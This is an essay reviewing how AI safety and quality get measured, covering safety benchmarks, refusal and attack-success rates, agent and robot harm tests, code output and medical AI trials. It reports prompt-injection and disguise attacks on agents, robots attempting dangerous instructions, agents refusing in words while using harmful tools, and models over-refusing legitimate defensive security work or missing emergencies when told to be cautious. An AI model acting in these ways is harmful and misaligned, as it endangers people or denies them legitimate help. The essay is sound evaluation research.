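Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Safetywashing* that many safety tests largely measured general ability. They applied principal component analysis to the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. They used this combination, which accounted for about 71% of the variation, as a capability score. For each safety test, they then calculated the rank correlation between the models' capability scores and their safety scores, arranged so that higher meant safer.

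| Test | Intended subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round restrictions | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
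| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, and Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low. They concluded that around half of the safety tests closely tracked capability or the computing power used in training. A company could train a larger model, report a higher score on one of these tests and call it progress in safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing".

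The clearest example is calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model is 90% sure of each answer and right 90% of the time, while another is 60% sure and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores, which measure the average squared gap between confidence and result, are 0.09 and 0.24. A lower score is better, so the first model looks better calibrated when it is only more accurate. Among the chat models, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 0.96, compared with 0.20 for a measure that isolates calibration error.

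A test with a high correlation can still be useful. If a more capable model gives fewer false answers about medicines, its users may well be safer, whatever the developer calls the improvement. The correlation is mainly a problem for someone who wants to know whether a particular safety technique worked. A low correlation is weak evidence that a test is good, since a test that assigned scores at random would also have one. As the last row of the table shows, the more capable models also knew more that would be useful to someone making a weapon, so general progress doesn't necessarily reduce overall risk.

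Later work supports part of this account but finds other problems. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. They reasoned that two tests of the same thing should rank models similarly. Tests of refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection often failed this check, with correlations between rankings that were frequently near zero or negative. Some safety tests did follow capability, as Ren and colleagues had found. The accuracy score on BBQ, a widely used bias test, agreed more closely with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias.

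In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must answer who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues note that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report for new commercial models.

A test's scoring format also affected how it ranked models, often more than its subject did. Desai and colleagues used a regression to predict how closely the rankings from two benchmarks would agree. Sharing a scoring format had about twice the weight of sharing a subject (0.275 against 0.138). When they grouped formats into just two categories, tests graded by a language model and all others, the weight of format rose to 0.526 and a shared subject no longer predicted closer agreement. A developer who replaced a multiple-choice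 safety test with a written one on the same subject might therefore choose a different model.

Weak agreement between bias tests doesn't prove that any of them is bad. Desai and colleagues point to the Apgar score for newborn babies, which combines five signs that need not rise and fall together. "Bias" may likewise cover several separate faults, in which case developers should report them separately. But even perfect agreement between two tests wouldn't show that either predicts unfair treatment. To find that out, someone would have to look at actual decisions, such as which tenants a landlord turns down after consulting the model.

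### The case for benchmarks

Despite these faults, benchmarks are good at showing that something has changed. *AIR-Bench 2024* gave the same prompts to four successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The average refusal rate on risks named in OpenAI's own policies fell from above 60% in the older versions to below 40% in the newest. This might mean weaker safeguards or fewer needless refusals, and we can't tell which from the rate alone. But the fall gave anyone using the model a reason to investigate without waiting for someone to get hurt.

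Running the same prompts on many models also makes large differences between them easy to see. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), an updated version of the benchmark, adds 21 risks from recent regulations, including autonomous cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces). GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 refused every prompt about depicting violence (a score of 1.00), while Mistral Large complied with every one (0.00). A difference that large is unlikely to result from noise or the wording of a few prompts.

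Benchmarks may be less repeatable than their supporters sometimes suggest. Desai and colleagues compared their model rankings with those from HELM, an established testing project. The average rank correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on four that required answers in an exact format, probably because HELM had shown the models worked examples first. Only three models appeared in both sets of results, so this is weak evidence either way, but it suggests that developers should keep the test instructions fixed when comparing versions of a model.

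A bad score is generally more informative than a perfect one. If a model gives a working recipe for a poison, the developer has found a fault, even if the prompt was artificial. A perfect score may only mean that the test was short. *AIR-BENCH Live* uses eight prompts for each of its narrowest categories, two in each of four languages. If a model failed on 5% of such prompts, and its failures were independent, it would have about a two-in-three chance of passing all eight. The weighting formula would then put its exposure at zero. But with WildChat's mix of requests, a model that failed on 5% of requests for sexual content would answer about 300 of them in every 100,000 requests overall.

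## Refusal rates and attack success rates

A model that refuses all eight prompts in a test category has a refusal rate of 100%, whether it can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones or refuses almost anything on that subject.

### How evaluators produce a refusal rate

A refusal rate can change with the evaluator's choice of prompts, model, grader or threshold for what counts as a refusal.

Blunt requests for poison recipes will usually produce a higher refusal rate than questions a chemistry student might also ask. The "model" includes its system prompt and any filter the provider runs in front of it. If the filter blocks a prompt, the evaluator has to decide whether to count that as a refusal by the model. The grader may be a program that searches for phrases such as "I can't help with that", which can wrongly count a reply as a refusal when it apologises and then answers anyway.

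The threshold for counting a reply as a refusal matters most for partly helpful replies. Suppose a model receives 200 dangerous prompts. It flatly refuses 150, replies to 30 with general information that leaves out the dangerous details, and answers 20 in full. Its refusal rate is 75% if the evaluator counts only flat refusals and 90% if they also count the partial replies. Someone comparing two companies' refusal rates needs to know which definition each company used.

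### Why a test needs harmless prompts

A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test that contained only harmful prompts. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2024) therefore built *XSTest* around 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). They added 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, so a model does well only if it answers the safe prompts and refuses the unsafe ones.

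Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, applied the same idea to tests that disguise the text of each prompt to see whether a model's safeguards still work. Evaluators usually send only harmful prompts in these tests, while tests of over-refusal use plain text. Zhang and colleagues sent 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones on the same themes to four small open models, both in plain text and in disguise. A language model labelled the refusals.

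| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, disguised | Harmless, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

Four models, including Mistral, refused between 91% and 99% of disguised harmful prompts. Mistral also refused 63% of disguised harmless prompts, up from 1% in plain text, so an evaluator who tested only harmful prompts might wrongly conclude that the disguise had made it much safer. Zhang and colleagues call the difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts the **harm gap**. For disguised prompts, it was 61 percentage points for Qwen and zero for Llama.

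Few people disguise their messages for innocent reasons, so a developer might want a model to refuse all disguised messages. Zhang and colleagues take no position on this, but they argue that a score based only on harmful prompts can't distinguish a model that does so from one whose refusals still depend on the content of the request.

They also sent the prompts undisguised, but with the test's usual instructions around them. Llama's refusal rate for harmless prompts rose from 10% to 83%, so the instructions caused most of the loss in its harm gap. Qwen's rate barely changed, from 11% to 12%. With a second type of disguise, Llama's harm gap was 18 points instead of zero, so the size of the effect depends on the disguise as well as the model. All four models are far smaller than the ones most people use.

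Testing a model only on harmful prompts can also hide progress. Tülu's developers published versions of the model from three successive stages of training. Between the first and the last, the refusal rate fell from 99% to 94% on disguised harmful prompts, a change small enough to be chance, and from 79% to 48% on disguised harmless prompts. The harm gap, which is the difference between the two rates, grew from 20 points to 46. The results on harmful prompts alone would have shown no improvement or a slight decline.

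Zhang and colleagues list twelve measurement defects, many of them in their own procedures. Six made models look safer than they were. For example, their grader counted a reply that only quoted the prompt as a refusal. They had written and tested a check for such replies but had not connected it to the program that ran the experiments. The software also recorded "could not measure" as "no", which made a failed measurement look like a model's failure to read the disguised text. Zhang and colleagues think safety gets overstated in this way because a broken safety test usually shows no successful attacks, and nobody looks for a bug after a result like that.

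### Weighing harmful answers against wrongful refusals

Sending both harmful and harmless prompts gives the evaluator two error rates, and one model may do better than another on one rate but worse on the other. For example, two hypothetical models might each receive a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate on harmful requests | 99% | 95% |
| Refusal rate on harmless requests | 8% | 1% |
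| Harmful requests answered | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless requests refused | 79,920 | 9,990 |

Model A gives 40 fewer harmful answers but wrongly refuses 69,930 more requests, or about 1,750 for each harmful answer avoided. A is therefore better only if one harmful answer is worse than that many wrongful refusals. An answer that helps someone poison a water supply could easily be that bad, but a crude joke probably isn't.

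The break-even point depends on how common harmful requests are, which is why the share of real requests matters so much for any refusal score. If p is the share of requests that are harmful, the break-even point is

(0.08 − 0.01) / (0.99 − 0.95) × (1 − p) / p = 1.75 × (1 − p) / p

If one request in 100 were harmful, it would fall to about 173. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, it is 1.75, so A's extra refusals look like a minor problem there even if they would be a very serious one in use.

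Even when the two rates are combined into a harm gap, evaluators still have to decide how bad a harmful answer is compared with a wrongful refusal. B ranks higher than A because its gap is 94 points and A's is 91, but this ranking gives equal weight to a one-point change in either rate. When one request in 1,000 is harmful, that amounts to assuming that a harmful answer is exactly as bad as 999 wrongful refusals.

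Wrongful refusals also differ in how much harm they do, and some affect people who urgently need help. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, so every refusal was a mistake. The three models tested, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the requests overall (19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama-3.3-70B).

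The models refused 43.8% of requests about making a system harder to attack and 34.3% of requests about analysing malicious software, but none of those about reading logs. They refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. They refused students who said they were authorised or on the defending team more often (21.8%) than those who didn't (11.6%). Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate such statements with people who are lying about their purpose.

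In these percentages, Campbell and colleagues counted both refusals, which they found using text patterns, and replies that recommended consulting a professional or gave only generic advice. Prompts that mention exploits may also involve different requests from prompts that don't, so the vocabulary may not explain the whole difference. A refusal rate also doesn't measure whether refusals caused the teams to lose more of their systems. A student can look the answer up elsewhere, although that takes time during an attack.

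### Putting a cost on both errors

Yusuf, Aditi and Mazed (2026), in *SentryBench*, tried to include the costs in the score itself. They tested agents, which are models that can operate software tools, in a simulated emergency control room. An agent could send a public alert, dispatch responders, look up a citizen's records or pass the case to a human. Some scenarios were real emergencies, some were ambiguous, and in others an attacker had inserted text to make the agent ignore an emergency or act without good reason. The harm score is the average over all scenarios of

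(cost of a missed emergency × missed) + (cost of an unwarranted action × taken)

where "missed" and "taken" are each 1 if the error occurred and 0 if it didn't. Yusuf and colleagues ran each model with no added defence, with an instruction not to act when in doubt, and with a gate that sent an action to a human only if the incoming text looked like an attack.

| Model | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Urgent cases missed | Harm score |
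|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | None | 2.7% | 37.5% | 0.85 |
| | Caution | 1.8% | 65.0% | 1.33 |
| | Gate | 0.0% | 35.0% | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 3.7% | 44.4% | 1.00 |
| | Caution | 0.0% | 100.0% | 1.80 |
| | Gate | 3.7% | 44.4% | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | None | 0.0% | 62.5% | 1.00 |
| | Caution | 0.0% | 100.0% | 1.60 |
| | Gate | 0.0% | 37.5% | 0.60 |

Every model had its worst harm score when instructed to be cautious. For both Claude models, an evaluator who looked only at attacks would still have preferred that instruction to no defence.

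These numbers are small. Haiku ran all 190 scenarios, but the other two models ran only 45, and Sonnet's fall from 3.7% to zero reflects a single attack. Some of the "missed" emergencies may also be cases that the agent handed to a human, because a handover is scored as correct only in certain scenarios. In a real control room, that person might well have sent an ambulance.

The paper doesn't state its penalties, but every score in the table matches a penalty of 9 for each missed emergency, averaged over the scenarios. The penalty for an unwarranted action didn't affect the scores, since no agent took one. So the scores rank the defences only by the number of emergencies missed, and they can't help an operator decide how many unwarranted actions to accept in order to catch one more emergency.

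The wording of a report also affected whether Haiku acted. Haiku missed 18% of emergencies described in call transcripts but 83% of those in short disaster messages. The filter that Microsoft's Azure service ran in front of GPT-5 blocked 11 to 15 attack prompts in each condition, but it also blocked some genuine emergencies. Yusuf and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the model's results separately from the whole system's.

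### What counts as a successful attack

If a grader counts every reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, the attack success rate is 100% minus the refusal rate. But a model may comply and still write something vague, wrong or useless. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that many published success rates were too high for this reason. Their scoring method gives refusals zero and scores other replies by how specific and convincing they are. Zhang and colleagues also got inflated counts from a yes-or-no grader, which marked 61% to 70% of replies to ordinary harmless prompts as successful attacks. They decided not to publish any attack success rates.

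An AI agent can refuse a request in words and still carry it out. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam et al., 2026) examined Agent Security Bench, which counts an attack as successful if the agent uses a harmful tool, even if the agent also refuses in words. Between 5% and 28% of the benchmark's recorded successes included a refusal. For GPT-5-mini, the attack success rate was 47.6% under the benchmark's rule and 36.7% when a refusal at any point disqualified a success. The benchmark's rule makes more sense if using the tool does the damage, such as deleting a file, because a refusal doesn't undo it. The second rule is better for measuring whether the agent kept cooperating with the attacker.

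Even with the rule fixed, the result depended on what the harmful tools were called. Karamchandani and colleagues changed only those names, keeping the task, the harmful action and the scoring the same, and the stricter rate shifted by 11.67 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 13.21 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. A similar change to another benchmark, AgentDojo, shifted GPT-4o-mini's rate by only half a point, which is within the range of chance. A ten-point improvement on one version of a benchmark may therefore disappear on another version.

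A low attack success rate can also mean that the agent is bad at tasks in general. *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 245 tasks in which an attacker had tampered with the tools, the messages or the user's request. Models that completed more of the users' tasks tended to resist fewer attacks (a correlation of −0.57). For example, attacks succeeded 48% of the time against o4-mini, which completed 21% of the tasks, and 30% of the time against Qwen3-235B, which completed 10%. Zong and colleagues suggest that stronger models follow instructions more readily, including malicious ones. A weaker agent might also fail at the attacker's task for the same reasons that it fails at the user's. The relation is loose, though, since GPT-4o completed even fewer tasks than Qwen3-235B but 42% of the attacks on it succeeded.

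Developers can partly separate these explanations by measuring ability and compliance independently. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) recommend testing what a model can do without its safeguards as well as how it behaves with them. They didn't have access to models without safeguards, so they tested chemistry knowledge with questions mild enough that the models would answer them. Gemini 1.5 Pro got about 45% right and OpenAI's o1 between 70% and 75%. Both complied with fewer than 15% of dangerous chemistry requests, but o1 could reveal more chemistry knowledge if the safeguards failed. Researchers have to measure uplift to find out how much that knowledge would help someone.

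### Robots that fail to cause harm

A robot that attempts a dangerous task and fails may look as harmless as one that refuses. On 18 September 2026, Robocurve, a company that tests robots, published RoboHarm, a set of trials in which three models operated a pair of robot arms. Each model received five instructions, such as stabbing a baby doll, putting a screwdriver in a toaster or placing a power bank in water. Each instruction was given 20 times per model, for 300 trials in all. Human reviewers scored each trial as refused, failed or completed, according to Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing*. The counts below come from Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*.

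| Model | Trials | Refused on safety grounds | Attempted | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 34 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 2 | 97 | 60 |
| MolmoAct2 | 100 | 0 | 71 | 6 |

MolmoAct2 would rank safest by a wide margin if we judged safety by completed harm, but the RoboHarm report attributes its low completion rate to limited capability. It is a specialised robot-control model that cannot refuse in words, and eight days earlier it had completed none of 100 trials on Robocurve's test of harmless tasks with stationery. If MolmoAct2 had completed its attempts as often as Astra did (62%), it would have carried out about 44 of the 100 instructions instead of six. A developer who improved its grip for good reasons would therefore also make it more dangerous.

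The equipment also affected the count. The robot arm overheated in 25 trials, and reviewers scored 22 of them as failed attempts. Excluding the overheated trials raises Astra's completion rate from 61.9% of attempts to 64.5%. With a better-cooled arm, the same model would probably have done slightly more harm.

Fable refused all 20 instructions to stab the doll and none of the other 80, which gives an overall refusal rate of 20%. The doll task was the only one that named a violent act and the only one with a human-like target, so we can't tell from the trials which of these Fable responded to. Robocurve used only one wording for each instruction, and a different wording might have given a different result.

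Text tests would not have predicted these refusal rates. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026), a larger study using the RoboHarm tasks, gave the same models the same kind of instruction in text and as controllers of a robot. Two models refused 76% and 100% of the text requests but did not refuse in any of their 201 trials on a real robot.

One reason may be that the software gives the model no suitable way to refuse. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) examined a widely used control program that lets the model exit only when the robot can't achieve a goal, and has no step for deciding whether the robot should pursue it. With this program, Astra refused none of 15 harmful instructions and completed four. The paper also tested a check that prompts the same model, before the arm moves, to say whether it would carry out the instruction. The check would have stopped all 15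 and flagged none of the harmless instructions. This is encouraging, but a check that missed 18% of harmful instructions would still have a 5% chance of catching all 15.

### Judging the answer instead of the refusal

OpenAI has moved away from refusal as the main aim of its safety training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) explains that OpenAI trained earlier models either to comply fully with a request or to refuse it. This works for openly malicious requests but not for questions that could have a good or a bad purpose. In OpenAI's example, someone who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework could be planning a display or building a bomb.

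The newer training scores the model's reply. A reply loses marks for breaking the safety policy, and loses more for a more serious violation. Replies that stay within the policy score higher the more helpful they are, and a refusal can earn credit for including a reason and a safe alternative. For the firework question, a good reply might give general safety advice but leave out the figures.

OpenAI used this method for GPT-5 and compared the model with o3, which it had trained to refuse. It also ran a controlled comparison of the two training methods. The company reports that the new method made replies safer, especially for questions with more than one possible purpose. It also reports that the remaining unsafe replies were less severe and that the model was considerably more helpful. The controlled comparison is the better evidence because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. Both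 comparisons rely on graders' ratings of text.

This kind of training makes the refusal rate harder to interpret. Suppose the earlier model, which flatly refused 150 of 200 dangerous prompts, gave partial replies to 30 and answered 20 in full, is retrained. It now flatly refuses 80, gives safe partial replies to 110 and answers 10 in full. The strict refusal rate has fallen from 75% to 40%, although the number of full answers has halved. To detect the improvement, an evaluator has to grade the content of the replies, and telling a harmless overview from a usable detail is much harder than spotting an apology.

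### Refusal rates as a regression check

A refusal rate is still an easy way to notice an unintended change between versions, such as the fall in GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Software developers call this a regression check. If the evaluator keeps the prompts, grader, threshold and system prompt the same, many of the faults described above matter less, because they affect both versions in roughly the same way. The test should include harmless prompts, so that it also detects an update that makes the model refuse everything.

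Because both versions receive the same prompts, the evaluator can look at only the prompts where the result changed. When Zhang and colleagues compared the first and last stages of Tülu's training, the result changed on five of the 100 disguised harmful prompts, each time from refused to answered. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all five would go the same way about 6% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a real change. If ten results had changed, the chance of all ten going the same way would be about 0.2%.

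Five changed replies are also few enough for the developer to read. If they leave out the dangerous details, the lower refusal rate may be an improvement. If one of them contains working instructions for a weapon, the developer has a reason to hold back the update, even though the refusal rate has barely changed.

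## Speed and volume as measures of quality and safety

Throughput and latency can be measured without a grader, unlike a refusal rate. The figures are ready the same day, while a mistake may take months to discover. Both measures are also close to what buyers pay for. A company that buys a customer-service chatbot usually wants to handle more enquiries with fewer staff, and the number of conversations per hour shows whether that is happening.

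Throughput can be a misleading measure of service quality because a chatbot that solves fewer problems may handle more conversations. Suppose 4,000 customers each have a problem, and anyone the chatbot fails to help starts another conversation. A chatbot that solves 80% of problems per conversation will handle about 5,000 conversations, while one that solves 50% will handle about 8,000. The worse chatbot has 60% more throughput, and if its answers are shorter, it probably has lower latency too.

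### Code written and software used

Software companies record nearly every step of their work, so researchers can follow an increase in volume from writing code towards delivering it to users. Developers usually submit their changes as pull requests, which colleagues review before merging them into the main code. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the company from January 2024 to April 2026, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

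By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 opened in early 2025. AI probably caused only part of this increase. He et al. compared developers who used AI with coworkers in the same months and estimated that AI had multiplied a developer's output by about 1.46. The exact size of this effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

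When a measure becomes a public target, people may raise the number without improving what it is meant to measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Developers could have met this target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, but they apparently didn't, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Bug fixes increased more than new features did, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or ones that AI had just introduced.

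The usual signs of quality barely moved. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change stayed flat. A merge normally means that a colleague has looked at the code, but the share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Total volume also grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, so for every 11 pull requests without human review in early 2025, there were about 99 by April 2026.

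People reviewed at least as much code overall as before. Human reviewers commented on about 39 of the original 100 pull requests and about 65 of the later 310. But they couldn't keep up with the increase, and managers couldn't see this from the count of merged pull requests.

He and colleagues treat the flat revert rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but add that it misses defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. A flat rate also means more faults in total when volume grows. They estimate that reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level while pull requests rose to 1.8 times. Reverts grew more slowly than pull requests, which looks like an improvement, but customers who run into the faults may care more about their total number.

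In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured the effect of AI as far as the release of finished software. They used data on more than 100,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, AI agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone.

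| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A manager who counted lines of code would therefore report a seventeenfold gain, and one who counted releases would report 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the people who still have to review changes and prepare releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for extra human attention. In a simplified version of their model, with a single stage and equal weight on both inputs, output is

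Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where C is the amount of code and H is human effort, and both start at 1. If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. If the amount of code grows without limit, output still rises by only 26%.

More releases may not lead to more use. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, where the number of new apps has generally risen since mid-2025. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps might be poor, or people might need more time to find them, and the data aren't enough to tell which. Downloads and ratings are also weak evidence of safety, since many people could download an app that leaks their passwords.

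Counting only code that passes automated tests is an obvious improvement on counting all of it, but it can still overstate how much of the code maintainers would accept. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied this in *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from real software projects. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of these, so METR treated a 68% acceptance rate as a perfect score. On that scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests. Without the adjustment, the difference was about 35 points.

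The maintainers rejected some pull requests for poor style and others because they broke unrelated code or failed to solve the problem. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests would not have been merged. This result somewhat understates what the models could do in practice, because they had one attempt and could not respond to comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so later models may do better. An earlier METR study also compared tests with human review, but it covered only 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff reviewed the work.

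METR found weak evidence that test scores were also improving faster than the maintainers' ratings, by about 10 percentage points a year. The difference shrank to 4 points, which could easily be due to chance, when METR included only models that had been the best available at their release. If the difference is real, a company that tracked its progress by test scores would overestimate both how good its AI tools were and how quickly they were improving.

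### Finished tasks and safe tasks

An AI agent can finish a task correctly and still do something harmful along the way. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from files that contain conflicting information. Each model worked through several harnesses, programs that let a model read files and take actions. For most tasks, another model graded the result against criteria for correctness and safety. In one task, the agent had to use a private calendar entry to choose a clinic appointment without revealing the entry in its reply.

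Out of 53,100 runs, 26,151 met every correctness criterion, but 2,589 of those (9.9%) failed at least one safety criterion. About 21% of the remaining runs did. Correct runs were therefore safer, but an operator who assumed that every correct run was safe would be wrong about one time in ten.

The number of finished tasks also did not reliably indicate which model was safer. Gemini 4 Carbon had the fourth-highest pass rate (58.7%) but failed a safety criterion in 20.6% of its runs. GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest pass rate, did so in 9.4% of its runs.

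Some of these failures matter much more than others. In a task about freight bills, 214 of 531 runs recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment, which could cost a business money. In another task, 422 of 531 runs failed a criterion that required a plan for collecting a child from school, but a run that didn't mention the child also failed. Koc and colleagues acknowledge that they had no principled way to measure harm.

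The grader was often wrong about individual failures. Human annotators confirmed only 10 of the 17 safety failures that they checked, along with 81 of 84 passes. This doesn't necessarily mean that the overall failure rate is too high. The grader failed 6% of all safety criteria and passed 94%, so even a few wrongful passes per hundred could balance the wrongful failures. Applying the annotators' results to those shares gives a corrected failure rate of

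0.06 × 10/17 + 0.94 × 3/84 ≈ 6.9%

which is close to the grader's 6%. With samples this small, the true rate could be quite different. An operator could perhaps use the grader to compare thousands of runs, but shouldn't rely on it to decide whether a particular run was safe.

Latency was even less informative than the number of finished tasks. A typical run took 1.31 minutes in the Pi harness and 2.86 minutes in the OpenClaw harness, but both had average pass rates of 45.2%. Making a system faster can also lower its quality. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 29.8% of attempts at its lowest reasoning setting and 48.9% at its highest. More reasoning generally takes longer, so an operator who lowered the setting to get faster replies could lose many correct answers.

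### Reading scans and treating patients faster

The strongest evidence that an AI system can increase speed without worse outcomes comes from breast screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden's programme. In the MASAI trial, software assigned each scan to one or two radiologists and helped them spot suspicious areas. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the research, reports that AI support in the trial reduced screen-reading workload by 44.2% and increased the number of cancers found at screening by 29%.

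Neither figure shows that women were better off, because a radiologist can reduce the workload by missing cancers, and some of the cancers that screening finds would never have caused symptoms. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's final screening. If the software had caused radiologists to miss dangerous cancers more often, this number should have gone up.

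| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who got a clear result) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two groups. The ratio of interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI support as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers, and they narrowly did so. But the result doesn't establish that AI support reduces interval cancers, since it is compatible with an 18% increase. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the results as "Fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the counts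 but stronger than the statistics support.

The higher sensitivity may also partly reflect the detection of more harmless cancers. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) in the AI group. Finding more harmless cancers would raise it even if the number of interval cancers stayed the same. The AI group had 1.4 more detected cancers per 1,000 women but only 0.21 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra detections were not matched by a drop in interval cancers within two years. Many may still have been worth finding early. To know how many, researchers would have to count deaths from breast cancer, which takes much longer.

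The timing of the results shows why people rely on the faster measures. Researchers could measure radiologists' workload as soon as the scans had been read. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an early analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without. This reassured researchers that detection had not fallen. The researchers enrolled the last women in December 2022 but did not publish the interval cancer results until January 2026.

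Both the Swedish trial and the software company reduced the amount of human checking. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* notes that about 90% of scans in the AI group went to a single reader, a larger reduction than the fall in human code review. But the trial's researchers looked more carefully for errors that the missing reviewer might have caught. They had a randomised comparison group and two years of later diagnoses, whereas the company had revert and merge rates, which depended partly on the review process that was changing.

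In an older trial of software that alerts doctors to strokes, a proxy measure, time to treatment, improved, but the effect on patient outcomes remains unclear. Some strokes happen because a clot blocks a large artery in the brain. Doctors can remove the clot in a procedure called a thrombectomy, which helps patients less the longer they wait. The software looks for a blocked artery on a scan and alerts the stroke team by phone. According to Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, the trial compared 103 patients treated after four hospitals began using the software with 140 treated before. AuntMinnie's *AI reduces treatment times in stroke patients* reports that treatment began 11 minutes sooner with the software.

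The abstract of *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (2023) also compares how many patients recovered enough to live independently with and without the software. The odds ratio was 1.3, which favours the software, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.42 to 4.0. If 40% of patients would have recovered this well without the software, the interval allows for anything between 22% and 73% with it, so the trial doesn't show whether the software helped patients recover.

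A trial would need to be far larger to settle the question. Suppose that treating patients 11 minutes sooner raised the share who recover from 40% to 42%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need roughly 9,500 patients in each group, before allowing for differences between hospitals. Treatment time is a reasonable proxy here because doctors have good independent evidence that delay harms stroke patients.

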